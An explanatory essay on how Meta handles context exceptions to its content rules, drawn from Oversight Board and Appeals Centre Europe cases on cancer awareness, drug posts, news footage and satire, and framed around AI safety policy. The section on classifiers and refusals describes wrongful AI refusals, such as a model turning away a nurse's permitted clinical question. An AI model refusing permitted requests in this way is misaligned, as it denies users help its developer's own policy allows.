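# What platform appeal decisions teach about context exceptions in AI safety policy

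## What is a context exception, and who publishes decisions about them?

Social media companies publish rules about what people may post, and most of those rules have exceptions. A context exception allows material that a rule would otherwise forbid, because of the material's purpose, its setting or the person speaking. Companies that build AI models write similar policies about what their models will help with, and they face the same difficulty, because a question about drug overdoses can come from a nurse or from someone who means to poison a relative. Social media companies have worked on the problem for longer. Two outside bodies, the Oversight Board and Appeals Centre Europe, review their decisions and publish rulings, reasons and statistics.

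Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity*, the nudity standard for Facebook and Instagram, treats an image of a bare breast differently depending on its context. If a health charity posts a photograph with the nipple visible and arrows pointing to early signs of cancer, the post stays up with a warning label, because the standard permits visible nipples in a medical or health context. If a painter copies the photograph onto canvas and posts a picture of the painting, that stays up too, though Meta shows it only to adults if the nudity is the focus of the image. If a business uses the photograph to advertise a sex chat line, the advertisement comes down. Advertisers must follow a stricter policy, Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, which rules out nudity even where an ordinary post could show it, apart from certain exceptions for art and health.

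Without exceptions, Meta would have to treat all of these posts alike. It would either remove the cancer notice by banning breasts or permit the chat line by allowing them. A reviewer can't decide from the breast alone and has to look at the caption, the account and the purpose of the post.

### Written exceptions, allowances and the purpose of a rule

The cancer notice relies on an exception written into the rule. Anyone can read it in advance, and a reviewer only has to check whether the post fits the description.

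Other posts break Meta's rules but stay up under its newsworthiness allowance, which senior staff grant case by case when they judge that the public interest in a post outweighs the risk of harm. Meta introduced the allowance in October 2016, after worldwide criticism for removing "Napalm Girl", the Vietnam War photograph of a naked child running from an attack. According to Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*, staff consider, among other things, whether the country is at war or holding an election, whether the speech concerns politics, and whether the country has a free press. Reviewers can flag candidates, which then go to Meta's Content Policy team. Meta documented only 44 allowances across all its services in the year to June 2025.

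A third route is an appeal to the purpose behind the rule, which Meta calls a "spirit of the policy" allowance. In April 2022, a medical trade union in Sri Lanka asked on Facebook for donations of medicines, when the country had run out of foreign currency and hospitals were running out of drugs. Meta's rules forbid asking for prescription drugs. The Oversight Board's *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023) decision found that the post did not fit the written exception for posts that discuss the affordability or accessibility of medicines. But the stated aim of the rule was to encourage safety, and in those months a strict reading worked against safety. Meta argued that the rule's own aim favoured the post and left it up, and the Board agreed with leaving it up. For a newsworthiness allowance, Meta instead weighs the public interest in a post against the harm that the rule guards against.

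Very few posts reach the people who can make such arguments. Most of a platform's decisions are made by classifiers (automated systems that sort content into categories such as allowed and blocked) and by first-line reviewers, whom Meta calls "at-scale" reviewers and who often work for outside contractors. Sending a post to one of Meta's internal teams instead is called escalation. Only those teams can issue an allowance, so a first-line reviewer who thought the Sri Lankan appeal obviously harmless would still have had to apply the ban. A classifier has even less discretion, because it reproduces a sorting that people settled when they built it and has no authority to set a rule aside.

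However, first-line reviewers do apply an allowance when Meta "scales" it, which means applying it to a whole category of posts. The Sri Lankan allowance was scaled from 27 April to 10 November 2022. During that time it was in effect a temporary written exception, because senior staff had already made the judgement and given reviewers a description to match posts against. Meta had issued similar allowances for Cuba, Lebanon and Ukraine, and the Board told it to consider writing an exception into the rule when it repeatedly uses an allowance in the same way.

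Reviewers don't always apply an exception even when it is written down. Meta's nudity standard has an exception for satire, but lists it among the provisions that need additional information or context to enforce. When an exception depends on the user's intent, Meta prefers reviewers not to infer it and removes the content if the intent is unclear, as it told the Oversight Board in a case about its policy on dangerous organisations. Meta reasonably argues that guesses about intent introduce bias and vary between reviewers, but people with a permitted purpose can lose their posts if they don't state it.

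### The Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its content decisions, and funds it through a trust from which Meta cannot take the money back. Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) put the first instalment, in 2019, at $130 million. In the more recent *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair Paolo Carozza announced funding through 2028 without giving a figure. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, citing Reuters, put it at $13 million, on top of an earlier commitment of at least $30 million a year. Meta appoints the trustees, who under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023) may dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how that member decided a case. These safeguards protect the Board in individual cases, but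 in the longer term it depends on Meta's willingness to renew its funding.

Users who posted or reported the content can appeal to the Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals, and Meta can refer cases that it considers significant and difficult. The Board looks for cases with the greatest potential to guide later decisions, so the ones it hears are far from a random sample of Meta's mistakes. The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) exclude WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram's direct messages. The Board upheld Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook and Instagram in May 2021 (Oversight Board's *How we do our work*), but as of late 2025 ordinary users could not appeal their own account suspensions to it. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025) reported plans for a pilot in which the Board would review account penalties. It also reported Carozza's remark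 that generative AI had led to "really preliminary" conversations with companies other than Meta.

A panel of five Board members considers each full case, which the Board calls a standard decision. At least one member is from the region that the content mainly affects. The panel can question Meta, commission research and take public comments. The whole Board sees the draft decision, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. The Board aims to publish within 90 days of announcing the case. Meta must carry out the ruling on the post unless doing so would break the law. For identical posts in a parallel context, Meta only has to examine whether applying the ruling is technically and operationally feasible.

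Most decisions of this kind also include recommendations, for instance to reword a rule or to tell users when a machine removed their post. Meta does not have to follow these recommendations, but it must respond to them, within 60 days according to MediaPost. Louise Turner of Meta reported that the company had responded to 326 by the end of 2025 (Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*).

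Since 2023 the Board has also issued summary decisions for cases in which Meta reversed itself after the Board pointed out the post, so the outcome is no longer disputed. A panel approves them without public comments or a vote of the full Board. They bind Meta on the post but have no value as precedent, as the Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) explains. A precedent guides or limits how later similar cases are decided, and under the charter the Board should treat its earlier decisions as "highly persuasive" when the facts and policies are substantially similar. A summary decision is therefore good evidence that Meta misapplied an exception but poor evidence of where the exception ends, because no one argued the other side.

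### The human-rights test

The Board checks a decision against Meta's rules and values, and then against a test from international human-rights law. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, lets a state restrict expression only if the restriction meets three conditions: legality, legitimate aim, and necessity and proportionality. The treaty does not bind Meta, which is not a state, but in 2021 Meta adopted a human-rights policy that commits it to respect the treaty. The Board uses the test to determine what that commitment requires.

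The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* decision, about a Brazilian user's Instagram post that a classifier had removed, is a clear example of how the test is applied.

*Legality* is about whether the rule is clear, precise and public. Meta's rules failed this test because this user could not have known from them that the post was allowed. Facebook's Community Standards permitted images of nipples for breast cancer awareness. Instagram's Community Guidelines, which Meta quoted to the user, mentioned mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but not cancer awareness, and Meta had not told Instagram users that the Facebook text took precedence.

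*Legitimate aim* means that the restriction must serve one of the purposes listed in the treaty: protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Meta argued that its nudity rule helps keep out child abuse images and intimate pictures posted without consent. The Board accepted this as protecting the rights of others, while noting that separate rules already ban both.

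A restriction meets the test of *necessity and proportionality* if it achieves its protective purpose, no less intrusive measure would do, and the loss is in proportion to the interest protected. Nothing suggested that anyone in the cancer pictures had not consented, so removing them protected nobody, and it took health information away during an awareness campaign. The Board also held that automated removal without safeguards such as human review on appeal was a disproportionate way to police adult nudity.

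The post fell squarely within Meta's written exception, so the Board could have overturned the removal without applying the test. By applying it, the Board also judged the wording of the rules and the systems that enforced them. The Board has applied the test to exceptions too. In the Sri Lankan case, it found that Meta had never told users about the "spirit of the policy" allowance, and held that secret discretionary exemptions fail the legality condition. It still let the allowance stand, because the flaw was Meta's failure to explain it and the allowance itself permitted more speech.

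Proportionality requires judgment because no formula fixes how much harm outweighs how much speech. Panel members can disagree, and the bylaws provide for dissenting views in the published decision. Anyone turning the test into instructions for a machine would find legality fairly easy to check and proportionality much harder.

### Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe has a legal basis that the Oversight Board lacks. Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online services, entitles users to take a dispute with an online platform to a certified out-of-court body. Ireland's media regulator certified the Centre on 26 September 2024 for five years, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025). The Centre started with a one-off grant from the Oversight Board's trust, so the money came originally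 from Meta. The regulator examined this funding and was satisfied that the Centre is independent of Meta. In the longer run, the Centre is meant to fund itself through fees it charges platforms.

Appeals Centre Europe covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. A user files a dispute, the Centre asks the platform for the content, and a reviewer decides whether the platform's decision was consistent with its own policies, including their exceptions, with reference to human rights (Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026)). If the platform does not send the content within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision, which is a ruling for the user. A default decision includes no finding about whether an exception applied.

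Appeals Centre Europe divides its work much as the platforms do. Under its *Rules of Procedure*, an ordinary case reviewer applies the platform's content policies. If those do not settle the dispute, the reviewer can pass it to a specialist, who may consider the platform's stated values, principles and policy exceptions in light of human-rights law.

Platforms must engage with the Centre in good faith, but its rulings do not bind them. Unlike the Board, which can pick its cases, the Centre has to rule on every case it gets, as ABC News' *Facebook, YouTube and TikTok users in Europe get forum* noted at the launch. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, over half of them eligible. With that many disputes, it publishes less detail about each one. The Centre planned from the start not to publish its individual decisions, according to an Associated Press story carried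 by MarketBeat, and it releases statistics and short case studies instead. Readers who want reasoning about where an exception ends therefore have to use the Board's decisions, though the Centre's publications give a sense of how often platforms get things wrong.

Other certified bodies exist. Gradoni and Ortolani counted seven in *Applicable Law in Out of Court Dispute Settlement* and found that they appeared to differ on which law to apply, though little was known about how they worked in practice.

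### Classifiers, judge models and refusals

Engineers train a classifier on examples that people have already labelled. The classifier gives each new post a score, roughly an estimate of the probability that the post breaks the rule, and the platform chooses thresholds for acting on it. The platform might remove posts that score above 0.9, have a person review those between 0.6 and 0.9, and leave the rest up. Lowering the removal threshold catches more violations but also takes down more innocent posts. If the training labels recorded only whether a nipple was visible, the cancer notice and the chat-line advertisement may well both score 0.97, and no threshold would separate them. To apply the exception, the classifier needs training labels that reflect it and evidence in a form it can process. The Brazilian post had the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the image, but Facebook's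 systems failed to recognise them.

A judge model is a language model that receives a written policy and decides whether a piece of content or a request breaks it. An operator gives it the post and the nudity rule, including the exceptions, and asks for a verdict, often with reasons. To change the rule, the operator edits the text, whereas a classifier usually needs new labelled examples and more training. A judge model can therefore be given the cancer exception in plain words. Like a first-line reviewer, though, it has only the policy and the post to go on, and it can't grant an allowance unless someone authorizes it to.

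A refusal is a model's failure to do what the user asked because of a policy or safeguard. Developers can train the model on examples of requests to decline, or they can add a separate classifier or judge model that checks the request before the model answers or the answer before the user sees it. Some refusals are explicit, such as a message that the model can't help. Others are easy to miss, such as a less complete answer or a fallback, in which a blocked request is rerouted to a less capable model. A refusal is wrongful if the developer's own policy, correctly applied, would permit the request, as when a model turns away the nurse with the overdose question even though its developer allows such clinical questions.

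## How have medical and educational exceptions been decided?

Most of the medical cases involve mistakes in applying an exception that nobody disputes. Meta has allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness since at least 2020 and agrees with the Oversight Board about which posts qualify, but has kept removing them. A smaller group is harder because the exception was vague, depended on guidance that users couldn't see, or didn't exist.

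### The breast cancer post

The Brazilian breast cancer post went up on Instagram in October 2020. It was a pink picture, matching the international awareness campaign "Pink October", with eight photographs of symptoms and labels such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five of the photographs showed nipples. The post had a Portuguese title, which Facebook's systems failed to read, but no other caption.

After the automated removal, the user appealed to Meta (then called Facebook). The company had reduced human review during the pandemic, and it is unclear whether a person looked at the appeal. Meta noticed the mistake only after the Board selected the case, and it restored the post in early December.

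According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA*, Meta accepted that its written exception covered the post but asked the Board not to hear the case. The Board's charter lets people bring a case when they disagree with the outcome of Meta's decision, and Meta argued that there was no longer any disagreement once the post was back up.

The Board answered that the disagreement only has to exist when the user exhausts Meta's appeals. Otherwise Meta could take cases away from the Board by correcting each error the Board pointed out, and the Board would become part of Meta's own appeals process. Meta also restored the post too late for the October campaign. The Board's rule seems right for any appeals body. If the Board had declined the case, Meta would have restored one post without having to explain why its classifier took it down.

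Meta also wanted the Board to judge only the outcome, and not whether a machine or a person had reached it. The Board did look at the method. It overturned the removal and made nine recommendations, most of them about automation. It asked Meta to:

- improve its detection of text on images, so that it stops wrongly flagging posts about breast cancer symptoms;
- tell users which specific rule they broke;
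- tell users when automation was used against their content, and what that means;
- let users appeal automated nudity removals to a human reviewer;
- continuously audit a statistically representative sample of automated removals, and reverse the mistakes;
- publish the number of automated removals under each rule and the proportion reversed after human review;
- make clear in the short version of Instagram's guidelines that the nudity ban is not absolute;
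- make clear in the long version that users may show nipples to raise awareness of breast cancer;
- explain that Facebook's Community Standards prevail where the two sets of rules conflict.

The Board accepted that Meta may need to quickly and automatically remove child abuse images and intimate pictures posted without consent. But it wanted Meta to do so under its separate rules against such images, rather than by over-enforcing the adult nudity rule.

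### The same mistake again

Meta improved its text detection in July 2021. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025), over 30 days in February and March 2023 the change helped send to human review an extra 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed. Meta also built a classifier that looks for health content in images, for which the Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) reports 1,000 posts from 21 March to 18 April 2023. The Board's *Educational posts about ovulation* (2023) reports 3,500 posts over 30 days for both changes together. This total appears to be the sum of the other two figures, although their date ranges overlap by only a week.

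Sending thousands of posts a month to human reviewers is an improvement. But Meta did not report how many of those posts the reviewers left up, or how many similar posts its systems went on removing, so nobody outside the company can calculate an error rate.

The mistakes continued. In the Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam*, a Facebook user had posted an animated video in April 2014 about how to check for breast cancer. Meta removed it nine years later, when it had fewer than 500 views, and the Board could not establish why. The rule Meta applied covered images of "real nude adults", so a cartoon arguably didn't need the exception. The user complained that Meta would not have removed images of male breasts, but Meta has also removed health information for men. In the Oversight Board's *Testicular Cancer Self-Check Infographics*, a cancer survivor had posted drawings of a man examining his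 testicles, and Meta removed them five years later.

The 2025 breast cancer decision covers 15 posts by users in eleven countries. They date from October and November 2024, four years after the Brazilian post. Six contained drawings of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four combined photographs with personal stories. Meta reversed all 15 removals after the Board raised them.

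Appeals Centre Europe independently found the same error. Its first report, *Transparency Report* (2025), describes a dispute that a user in Poland submitted in March 2025, after Facebook removed an image of someone examining themselves for testicular cancer. The Centre found that Meta's exception for self-examination covered the image and recommended restoring it with a warning screen. The Centre published only a few sentences about the case, with nothing about the caption or whether Facebook complied.

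Meta agreed, every time the Board asked, that the existing exception covered these posts, so the fault was in applying the exception, and rewording it would not have saved any of them. Better text detection helps when a system can't read the words on a picture, but it won't necessarily help with a photograph of a nipple tattoo. Human appeals and audits could catch errors whatever their cause, but those are the recommendations Meta did not carry out. It declined to guarantee human appeals, saying that reviewers already handle most appeals except when it lacks capacity. It said it was already doing the audit work but published nothing to show this, and by 2025 the Board considered the recommendation unaddressed.

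The Board thinks human review of appeals might have caught the 15 errors. It might have, but if people review most appeals, a human reviewer may well have rejected some of those 15. The case for an audit is stronger, because a random sample of removals would show how often they are mistaken and which kinds of post are wrongly removed. Fifteen posts picked from users' appeals can't show how often Meta gets cancer posts wrong.

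### Exceptions that reviewers could not follow

The two posts in the Oversight Board's ovulation decision, both from March 2023, needed more interpretation than a cancer notice. One was a photograph of four types of cervical mucus, each labelled with its level of fertility, in a Facebook group for women in Pakistan with reproductive health problems. The other was an Instagram video of vaginal discharge on someone's fingers, with a long Spanish caption about recognising ovulation. Meta removed both under its ban on "imagery of sexual activity", because its policy counts vaginal secretions among the possible by-products of sex. It later agreed that the exception for medical and health contexts applied.

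A classifier that saw only the video could hardly be expected to get this right, because the evidence was in the caption and in the account's description, which was about menstrual and vaginal health. Recognising the words "breast cancer" would not have helped either post.

In the Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023), the problem was the rules themselves. An American couple who identify as transgender and non-binary had posted two pictures of one or both of them bare-chested, with their nipples covered by tape or hands. The captions said that one of them would soon have top surgery, which creates a flatter chest, and linked to a fundraiser for it. Meta removed both posts as sexual solicitation.

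Meta's public rule banned implicit offers of sex accompanied by a sexually suggestive element. Its internal guidance was much broader. Reviewers had to treat links to social media profiles and some payment sites as an offer, and breasts covered by hands or objects as a suggestive pose. A reviewer who followed this guidance closely could mistake a surgery fundraiser for an advertisement for sex. Meta acknowledged that reviewers sometimes removed innocent posts by applying the guidance too technically.

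The nudity standard was no easier to apply. It had exceptions for breastfeeding, birth, protest, mastectomy, cancer awareness and gender confirmation surgery, plus at least 18 internal factors. A reviewer had to judge the sex of the person in the picture, then their gender identity, then whether surgery was involved and how much scarring was visible. The guidance banned the nipples of trans women after breast augmentation unless there was scarring over the nipple. For mastectomies, it counted the area where the breast had been as "scarring" even if no scar was visible. Reviewers had to allow a picture from someone who identified as non-binary but remove the same picture from a woman who was not transgender.

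Each of these exceptions presumably made sense to whoever added it, but together they were too many for a reviewer to apply quickly. The Board called the standard unworkable and recommended clear criteria that do not discriminate by sex or gender. It noted that Meta could use age limits and warning screens instead of removing content. Some Board members wanted a rule that ignored sex and gender altogether, while others doubted that such a rule would let Meta keep out intimate pictures posted without consent. When the Board decided the 15 cancer cases in 2025, Meta's standard still defined nudity to include "uncovered female nipples".

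The couple's posts also show how repeated review can make wrongful removal more likely. Human reviewers cleared the first post after three users had reported it, but a fourth report led another reviewer to remove it. Reviewers cleared the second post twice and removed it on the third review. A cleared post can still be reported again, and a single decision against it is enough to take it down. If each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of wrongly removing a post, the chance that it is removed within four reviews is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Posts on contested subjects attract more reports, so they face a higher risk even if every reviewer is equally good.

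Meta's public rules and internal guidance still conflicted in 2026, when the Oversight Board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* dealt with exceptions for raising awareness. An Indian news organisation had posted a video of a man groping a woman on a bus, with a caption about women's safety. A self-described journalist in Brazil had posted a video of a man on a bus holding his genitals through his clothes. Several human reviewers assessed the videos, as did policy specialists in the Indian case. Meta later conceded that all of them had made the wrong decision.

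In the Indian case, the policy allowed people to share footage of non-consensual touching to raise awareness if it had no "sensational context", which Meta did not define. In the Brazilian case, the public rule banned secretly taken images only if the intent was to mock, sexualise or identify the person filmed. The internal guidance extended the ban to posts that condemned a man for masturbating in public and identified him, as a woman warning other passengers might want to do.

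The Board found clear signs in both captions that the videos were meant to raise awareness, and neither video identified the woman who filmed it. It agreed with Meta's decision to restore the videos with an age limit and a warning screen. But the warning screen also stopped the platform from recommending them, and the Board objected that this defeats the purpose of an exception for raising awareness. It also acknowledged the opposite risk, that people present shocking footage as awareness-raising to attract an audience and earn money.

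### Drugs and the user's intent

Posts about drugs can be harder to judge than nudity, which is visible, because a patient asking a question and a dealer starting a sale can use the same words. In the Oversight Board's *Asking for Adderall®*, a user in a private Facebook group for adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) asked how to talk to a doctor about Adderall, a prescription stimulant. It had worked for this user before, and they worried that asking for it by name would look like drug-seeking. The post began with a content warning about medication and addiction.

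Meta's classifier gave the post a low score, so it stayed up for almost two months. Then Meta drew it in a random sample for training the classifier. A human reviewer labelled it a violation, so Meta removed it, and a second reviewer rejected the user's appeal. Because the account already had strikes, the removal triggered a 30-day restriction, which expired before Meta restored the post.

So the classifier was right and both people were wrong. The mistake could also have spread, since the reviewer's label was meant to train the classifier to recognize violations. Meta corrected the label only after the Board took the case. Adding human reviewers is not much of a safeguard if they don't understand the exception.

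Meta's rules were easy to misunderstand because the company treated "pharmaceutical" and "non-medical" drugs differently but published no definition of either. Internally, it put Adderall in the first category when people used it as intended and in the second when a post discussed using it to get high. Meta told the Board that it had no way to assess a user's intent, and that dealers and people with addictions might infiltrate medical groups. The Board relied on what the user had written and found no direct or immediate connection between the post and possible harm. It held that the clearly stated purpose and the content warning together sufficiently addressed the risk of abuse. This doesn't fully resolve Meta's concern, because a dealer can copy a patient's phrasing. But this user was asking for advice, not pills, so allowing the post would have done little harm even if it was insincere.

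Meta (2022) agreed to publish the two definitions. The Board had also asked for regular checks of how accurately reviewers apply the drug rules, and Meta answered that it already tracked removals and restorations. The Oversight Board's *Medicine-Related News in Malaysia* (2026) points out that this is a different measurement. Restoration figures depend on who appeals, while an accuracy check independently reviews moderators' decisions. In the Malaysian case, Meta had removed six news posts by a Chinese-language newspaper, on subjects such as drug prices and medical insurance, apparently because they included pictures of pills or branded medicines. It had also taken down the newspaper's Facebook page. None of the posts offered or requested drugs, and Meta restored the posts and the page once the Board selected the cases. Appeals Centre Europe reported a similar dispute from Cyprus, in which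 Facebook restored a suspended group after the Centre found that an exception for discussing the medical merits of prescription drugs should have covered the group's content.

Sometimes a post should stay up even though no exception covers it. In July 2021, a spiritual school in Brazil posted a picture of ayahuasca, a psychoactive plant brew that Indigenous and religious groups in South America use in ceremonies. Meta's systems flagged the post because it was trending, and a reviewer removed it. Meta justified the removal by citing a heart emoji, the word "medicine" and the claim that the brew "can help you". Its rules allowed people to discuss the medical or scientific merits of such drugs and to campaign for legalisation, but not to speak positively about religious use.

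In *Ayahuasca brew*, the Oversight Board restored a post even though it agreed that the post broke Facebook's rule. The user had not explained how to take the brew or where to get it, and research did not link controlled ceremonial use to serious harm. The Board recommended an exception for traditional and religious uses supported by historic evidence.

Some members objected that reviewers could not administer such an exception and that other users would exploit it by claiming a tradition. A minority went further than the majority and wanted Meta to remove these drugs from its internal list altogether. Reviewers would then only have to check the name of the substance, not decide whether praise for it was religious. The proposal makes sense for enforcement, but it would also permit praise for recreational use, which the Board's reasoning about ceremonies doesn't support.

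Meta changed the rule in 2023. According to Meta's *Enabling Discourse on Substance Use in Traditional or Religious Contexts* (2025), the Board measured a 10.8% rise in Facebook posts mentioning ayahuasca between 2021 and 2023. About 5% of those posts were positive about an experience with it. This is weak evidence that the change worked, because much of the period came before the new rule and interest in ayahuasca may have been growing anyway.

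The Oversight Board has also found Meta too lenient, and in a case about ketamine it ordered the company to remove a post that it had left up. The Board recommended clearer rules on paid partnerships, and wanted Meta to allow posts about using pharmaceutical drugs that may cause a high only if the use takes place in a "supervised medical setting". Gizmodo noted that this phrase is hard to interpret when start-ups can mail controlled drugs to people's homes.

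Meta allowed the Sri Lankan appeal for medicines because of the purpose of its drug rule, a decision that depended on facts no reviewer could have found in the post. The Oversight Board relied on Meta's internal examples, such as a discount on a prescription or a tip about which pharmacy sells an allergy drug, to place the appeal outside the written exception. Users could not see those examples and might well have thought that the exception covered an appeal about a shortage.

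The Board then weighed the shortage against the dangers of donated medicine. The World Health Organization warns that such drugs may be expired or badly stored, and some could be misused. The Board decided that the acute need outweighed these risks, partly because local authorities and aid organisations could manage them. Meta had relied on news coverage, economic analysis and statements by medical authorities to establish the need. It first issued the allowance for two weeks, then kept renewing it until new donations and government spending had eased the shortage. Meta's *Donation of Pharmaceutical Drugs to Sri Lanka* includes a commitment to explain such allowances in the public rules.

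Because of how Meta routes posts to reviewers, the allowance could also apply to Sinhala posts from outside Sri Lanka. Meta mentioned no such extension for Tamil, the country's other official language, and the Board warned that this could unintentionally discriminate against Tamil and Muslim minorities.

### Which facts mattered

The table lists the main facts that counted in these cases and whether a reviewer or classifier could find them in the post.

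| Factor | Where it mattered | Can it be read from the post? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The Adderall user wanted advice on talking to a doctor; the bus videos condemned harassment | Yes, but not whether the user is sincere |
| Accompanying text | The title of the Brazilian cancer picture; the content warning on the Adderall post; the ovulation captions | Yes, if the system can read the language and any words inside the image |
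| Speaker | The couple's gender identity; the spiritual school; the Malaysian newspaper | Partly: the post or profile may state it, but often can't prove it |
| Audience | Groups for people with ADHD and for women with reproductive health problems | No: it takes the group's description, and members may have other motives |
| Risk of imitation | The ayahuasca post gave no instructions and no source of supply | Partly: instructions are visible, but judging the danger takes outside knowledge |
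| Availability of an age limit or warning screen | The bus videos; the Polish self-examination image (warning screen only) | No: it depends on the platform's tools |
| Conditions outside the platform | The medicine shortage in Sri Lanka | No: it takes current and reliable news |

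## How have exceptions for art, satire and news been decided?

Most of the medical posts fitted a written exception that Meta had failed to apply. News footage and political art more often break a rule outright, because the slur or the injured body is part of what the user wants to show. Such a post can stay up if Meta grants it a newsworthiness allowance, or if a reviewer recognises it as criticism, satire or reporting that a written exception covers.

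### How Meta grants a newsworthiness allowance

Only Meta's Content Policy team can grant an allowance, so if a first-line reviewer removes a post without escalating it, nobody weighs the public interest.

Meta's policy team weighs what the public gains from seeing a post against physical, emotional and financial harm. According to Meta, it matters whether the post reveals an imminent threat to public health or safety, or expresses a view under debate in a political process. The team also considers the country's circumstances and press freedom. Anyone's post can qualify, and Meta doesn't presume that a politician's words are newsworthy.

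If the team decides in favor of the public interest, it also decides how widely the allowance applies. A "narrow" allowance covers one post, while a scaled one might cover every use of a phrase. The team can also put a warning screen over the post or limit it to adults.

| Year to 1 June | Allowances documented | For politicians | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68 | 13 | not given |
| 2023 | 69 | 9 | 17 |
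| 2024 | 32 | 14 | 6 |
| 2025 | 44 | 20 | 6 |

Politicians received 19% of the allowances in the first of these years and 45% in the last. Meta doesn't explain the rise. These figures don't measure how much content the allowance protects, because they are counts of decisions and a single scaled allowance could cover thousands of posts.

The Oversight Board's *Sudan graphic video* decision found that users can't predict when Meta will grant a newsworthiness allowance. Meta's policy doesn't define "newsworthy", and the Board warned that without clear principles and good examples, the allowance would probably be applied arbitrarily. Meta has since published four examples, but it still states that it removes even newsworthy content when leaving it up "presents a risk of harm". Read literally, this would rule out nearly every allowance without weighing newsworthiness against harm, since nearly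 every post that breaks a rule carries some risk of harm.

The escalation step is just as unclear. When the Board asked Meta to publish criteria for it, Meta pointed to the factors it had already published. But those factors cover how the policy team should judge a post once it has been escalated, not which posts a first-line reviewer should escalate.

### News footage

In May 2021, a regional news outlet in Colombia shared a 22-second video of a march against the president, Iván Duque, and his tax reform. The marchers' chant included "marica", a slur for gay men that many Colombians also use to mean "dude" or "idiot". One reviewer removed the post for hate speech, another rejected the outlet's appeal, and neither escalated it.

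In its *Colombia protests* decision, the Oversight Board agreed that a word in a videoed protest chant was a slur and that no written exception applied. It still held that Facebook should have granted an allowance, because the outlet had posted the video during widespread protests, the chant was mainly about the president, and the slur occurred only once. The Board said the public interest was in the protest rather than in the slur itself.

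Meta granted an allowance for another video from protests in Colombia, which showed alleged police brutality and had a slur audible in the background. That slur was incidental, whereas the marchers in the first video chanted theirs at the president. But the first video never reached anyone who could have compared the two.

The Sudanese video stayed down for weeks even though it reached the right people. A user posted it the day after the military coup of 25 October 2021. It showed a person lying beside a car with a severe head wound and a detached eye, and the caption urged people not to trust the military. Meta's systems flagged the video and a reviewer removed it. The stated aims of Meta's rule on graphic content allowed such content when it raises awareness, but the rule itself banned every video of dismemberment outside a medical setting, and the reviewers' internal instructions had no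 exception for raising awareness either.

Meta granted an allowance on 29 October but, because of an internal miscommunication, didn't restore the post until 2 December. In the meantime, it barred the user from posting for 30 days. A five-week delay removes much of the value of a video meant to warn people about soldiers in the streets.

The Oversight Board also doubted that an allowance could ever work for this kind of footage. Meta granted 17 allowances under its graphic violence rule in the year to March 2022, and removed 90.7 million pieces of content under the same rule in the first nine months of 2021. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and most of those removals presumably had nothing to do with human rights. But if one removal in a million was a mistake of this kind, Meta should have granted about 90 allowances in those nine months.

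The Board therefore recommended a written exception for videos that document human rights abuses, with a warning screen. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Graphic Video*, Meta promised to study the idea and said that a general allowance would be difficult at its scale. The problem recurs in the Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran*, published in September 2026, which is about two more users who appealed after Meta removed awareness-raising footage from Instagram.

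A written exception doesn't guarantee a better result, though. In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in India reported the Taliban's announcement that schools and colleges for women and girls would reopen in March. Meta's rules allowed news reporting on terrorist groups, but Meta removed the post as praise for one and limited the newspaper's use of Facebook. FX Empire, a financial news site, reported that the newspaper's appeal went to a special queue and nobody reviewed it.

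Meta reversed the decision once the Oversight Board selected the case. The Board traced the error partly to Meta's internal guidance, which listed any content that "seeks to make others think more positively" about a dangerous organisation as an example of praise. An accurate report of good news can easily have that effect. The Board told Meta to delete the example and make clear to reviewers that news reports may include positive statements.

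### Art and satire

In art and satire, the offensive words often belong to someone the author is attacking. Nightingale's *Facebook Oversight Board overrules decision on user's Armenian Genocide meme* describes a December 2020 post that adapted the "two buttons" cartoon, in which a character can't decide which button to press. The user gave the character a Turkish flag for a face, and labeled one button with a denial of the Armenian genocide and the other with a claim that the Armenians had deserved it.

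Facebook removed the meme as hate speech. The second button was hateful on its own, but the joke was that nobody can consistently hold the positions on both buttons. A majority of the Board restored the meme, while a minority thought the user's purpose wasn't clear enough. Facebook's exception for satire wasn't in its public rules at the time, so the user could hardly have relied on it.

The Board reached a similar result in its Wampum Belt decision. An Indigenous North American artist had posted a picture of a beaded belt titled "Kill the Indian / Save the Man", a phrase associated with the boarding schools that separated Indigenous children from their culture. Facebook's systems detected the title and human reviewers removed the post, although the rest of the text made clear that the artist was commemorating the victims of those schools.

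According to the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, the Board held in both cases that users don't have to state their intent if the whole post makes it clear. Meta's reviewers couldn't apply this principle to the Argentine poem because they didn't see the whole post.

The poet posted the poem as eight Instagram images in January 2025, days before protests against President Javier Milei. In the second image, the poet told readers that they might not feel affected because they weren't a "puto" or a "trava" (slurs for gay men and trans women), or a woman, a pensioner or a student. Meta's systems sent only this image to a reviewer, who removed it. A second reviewer agreed. Meta's policy experts, who could see all eight images, restored it after the Board selected the case.

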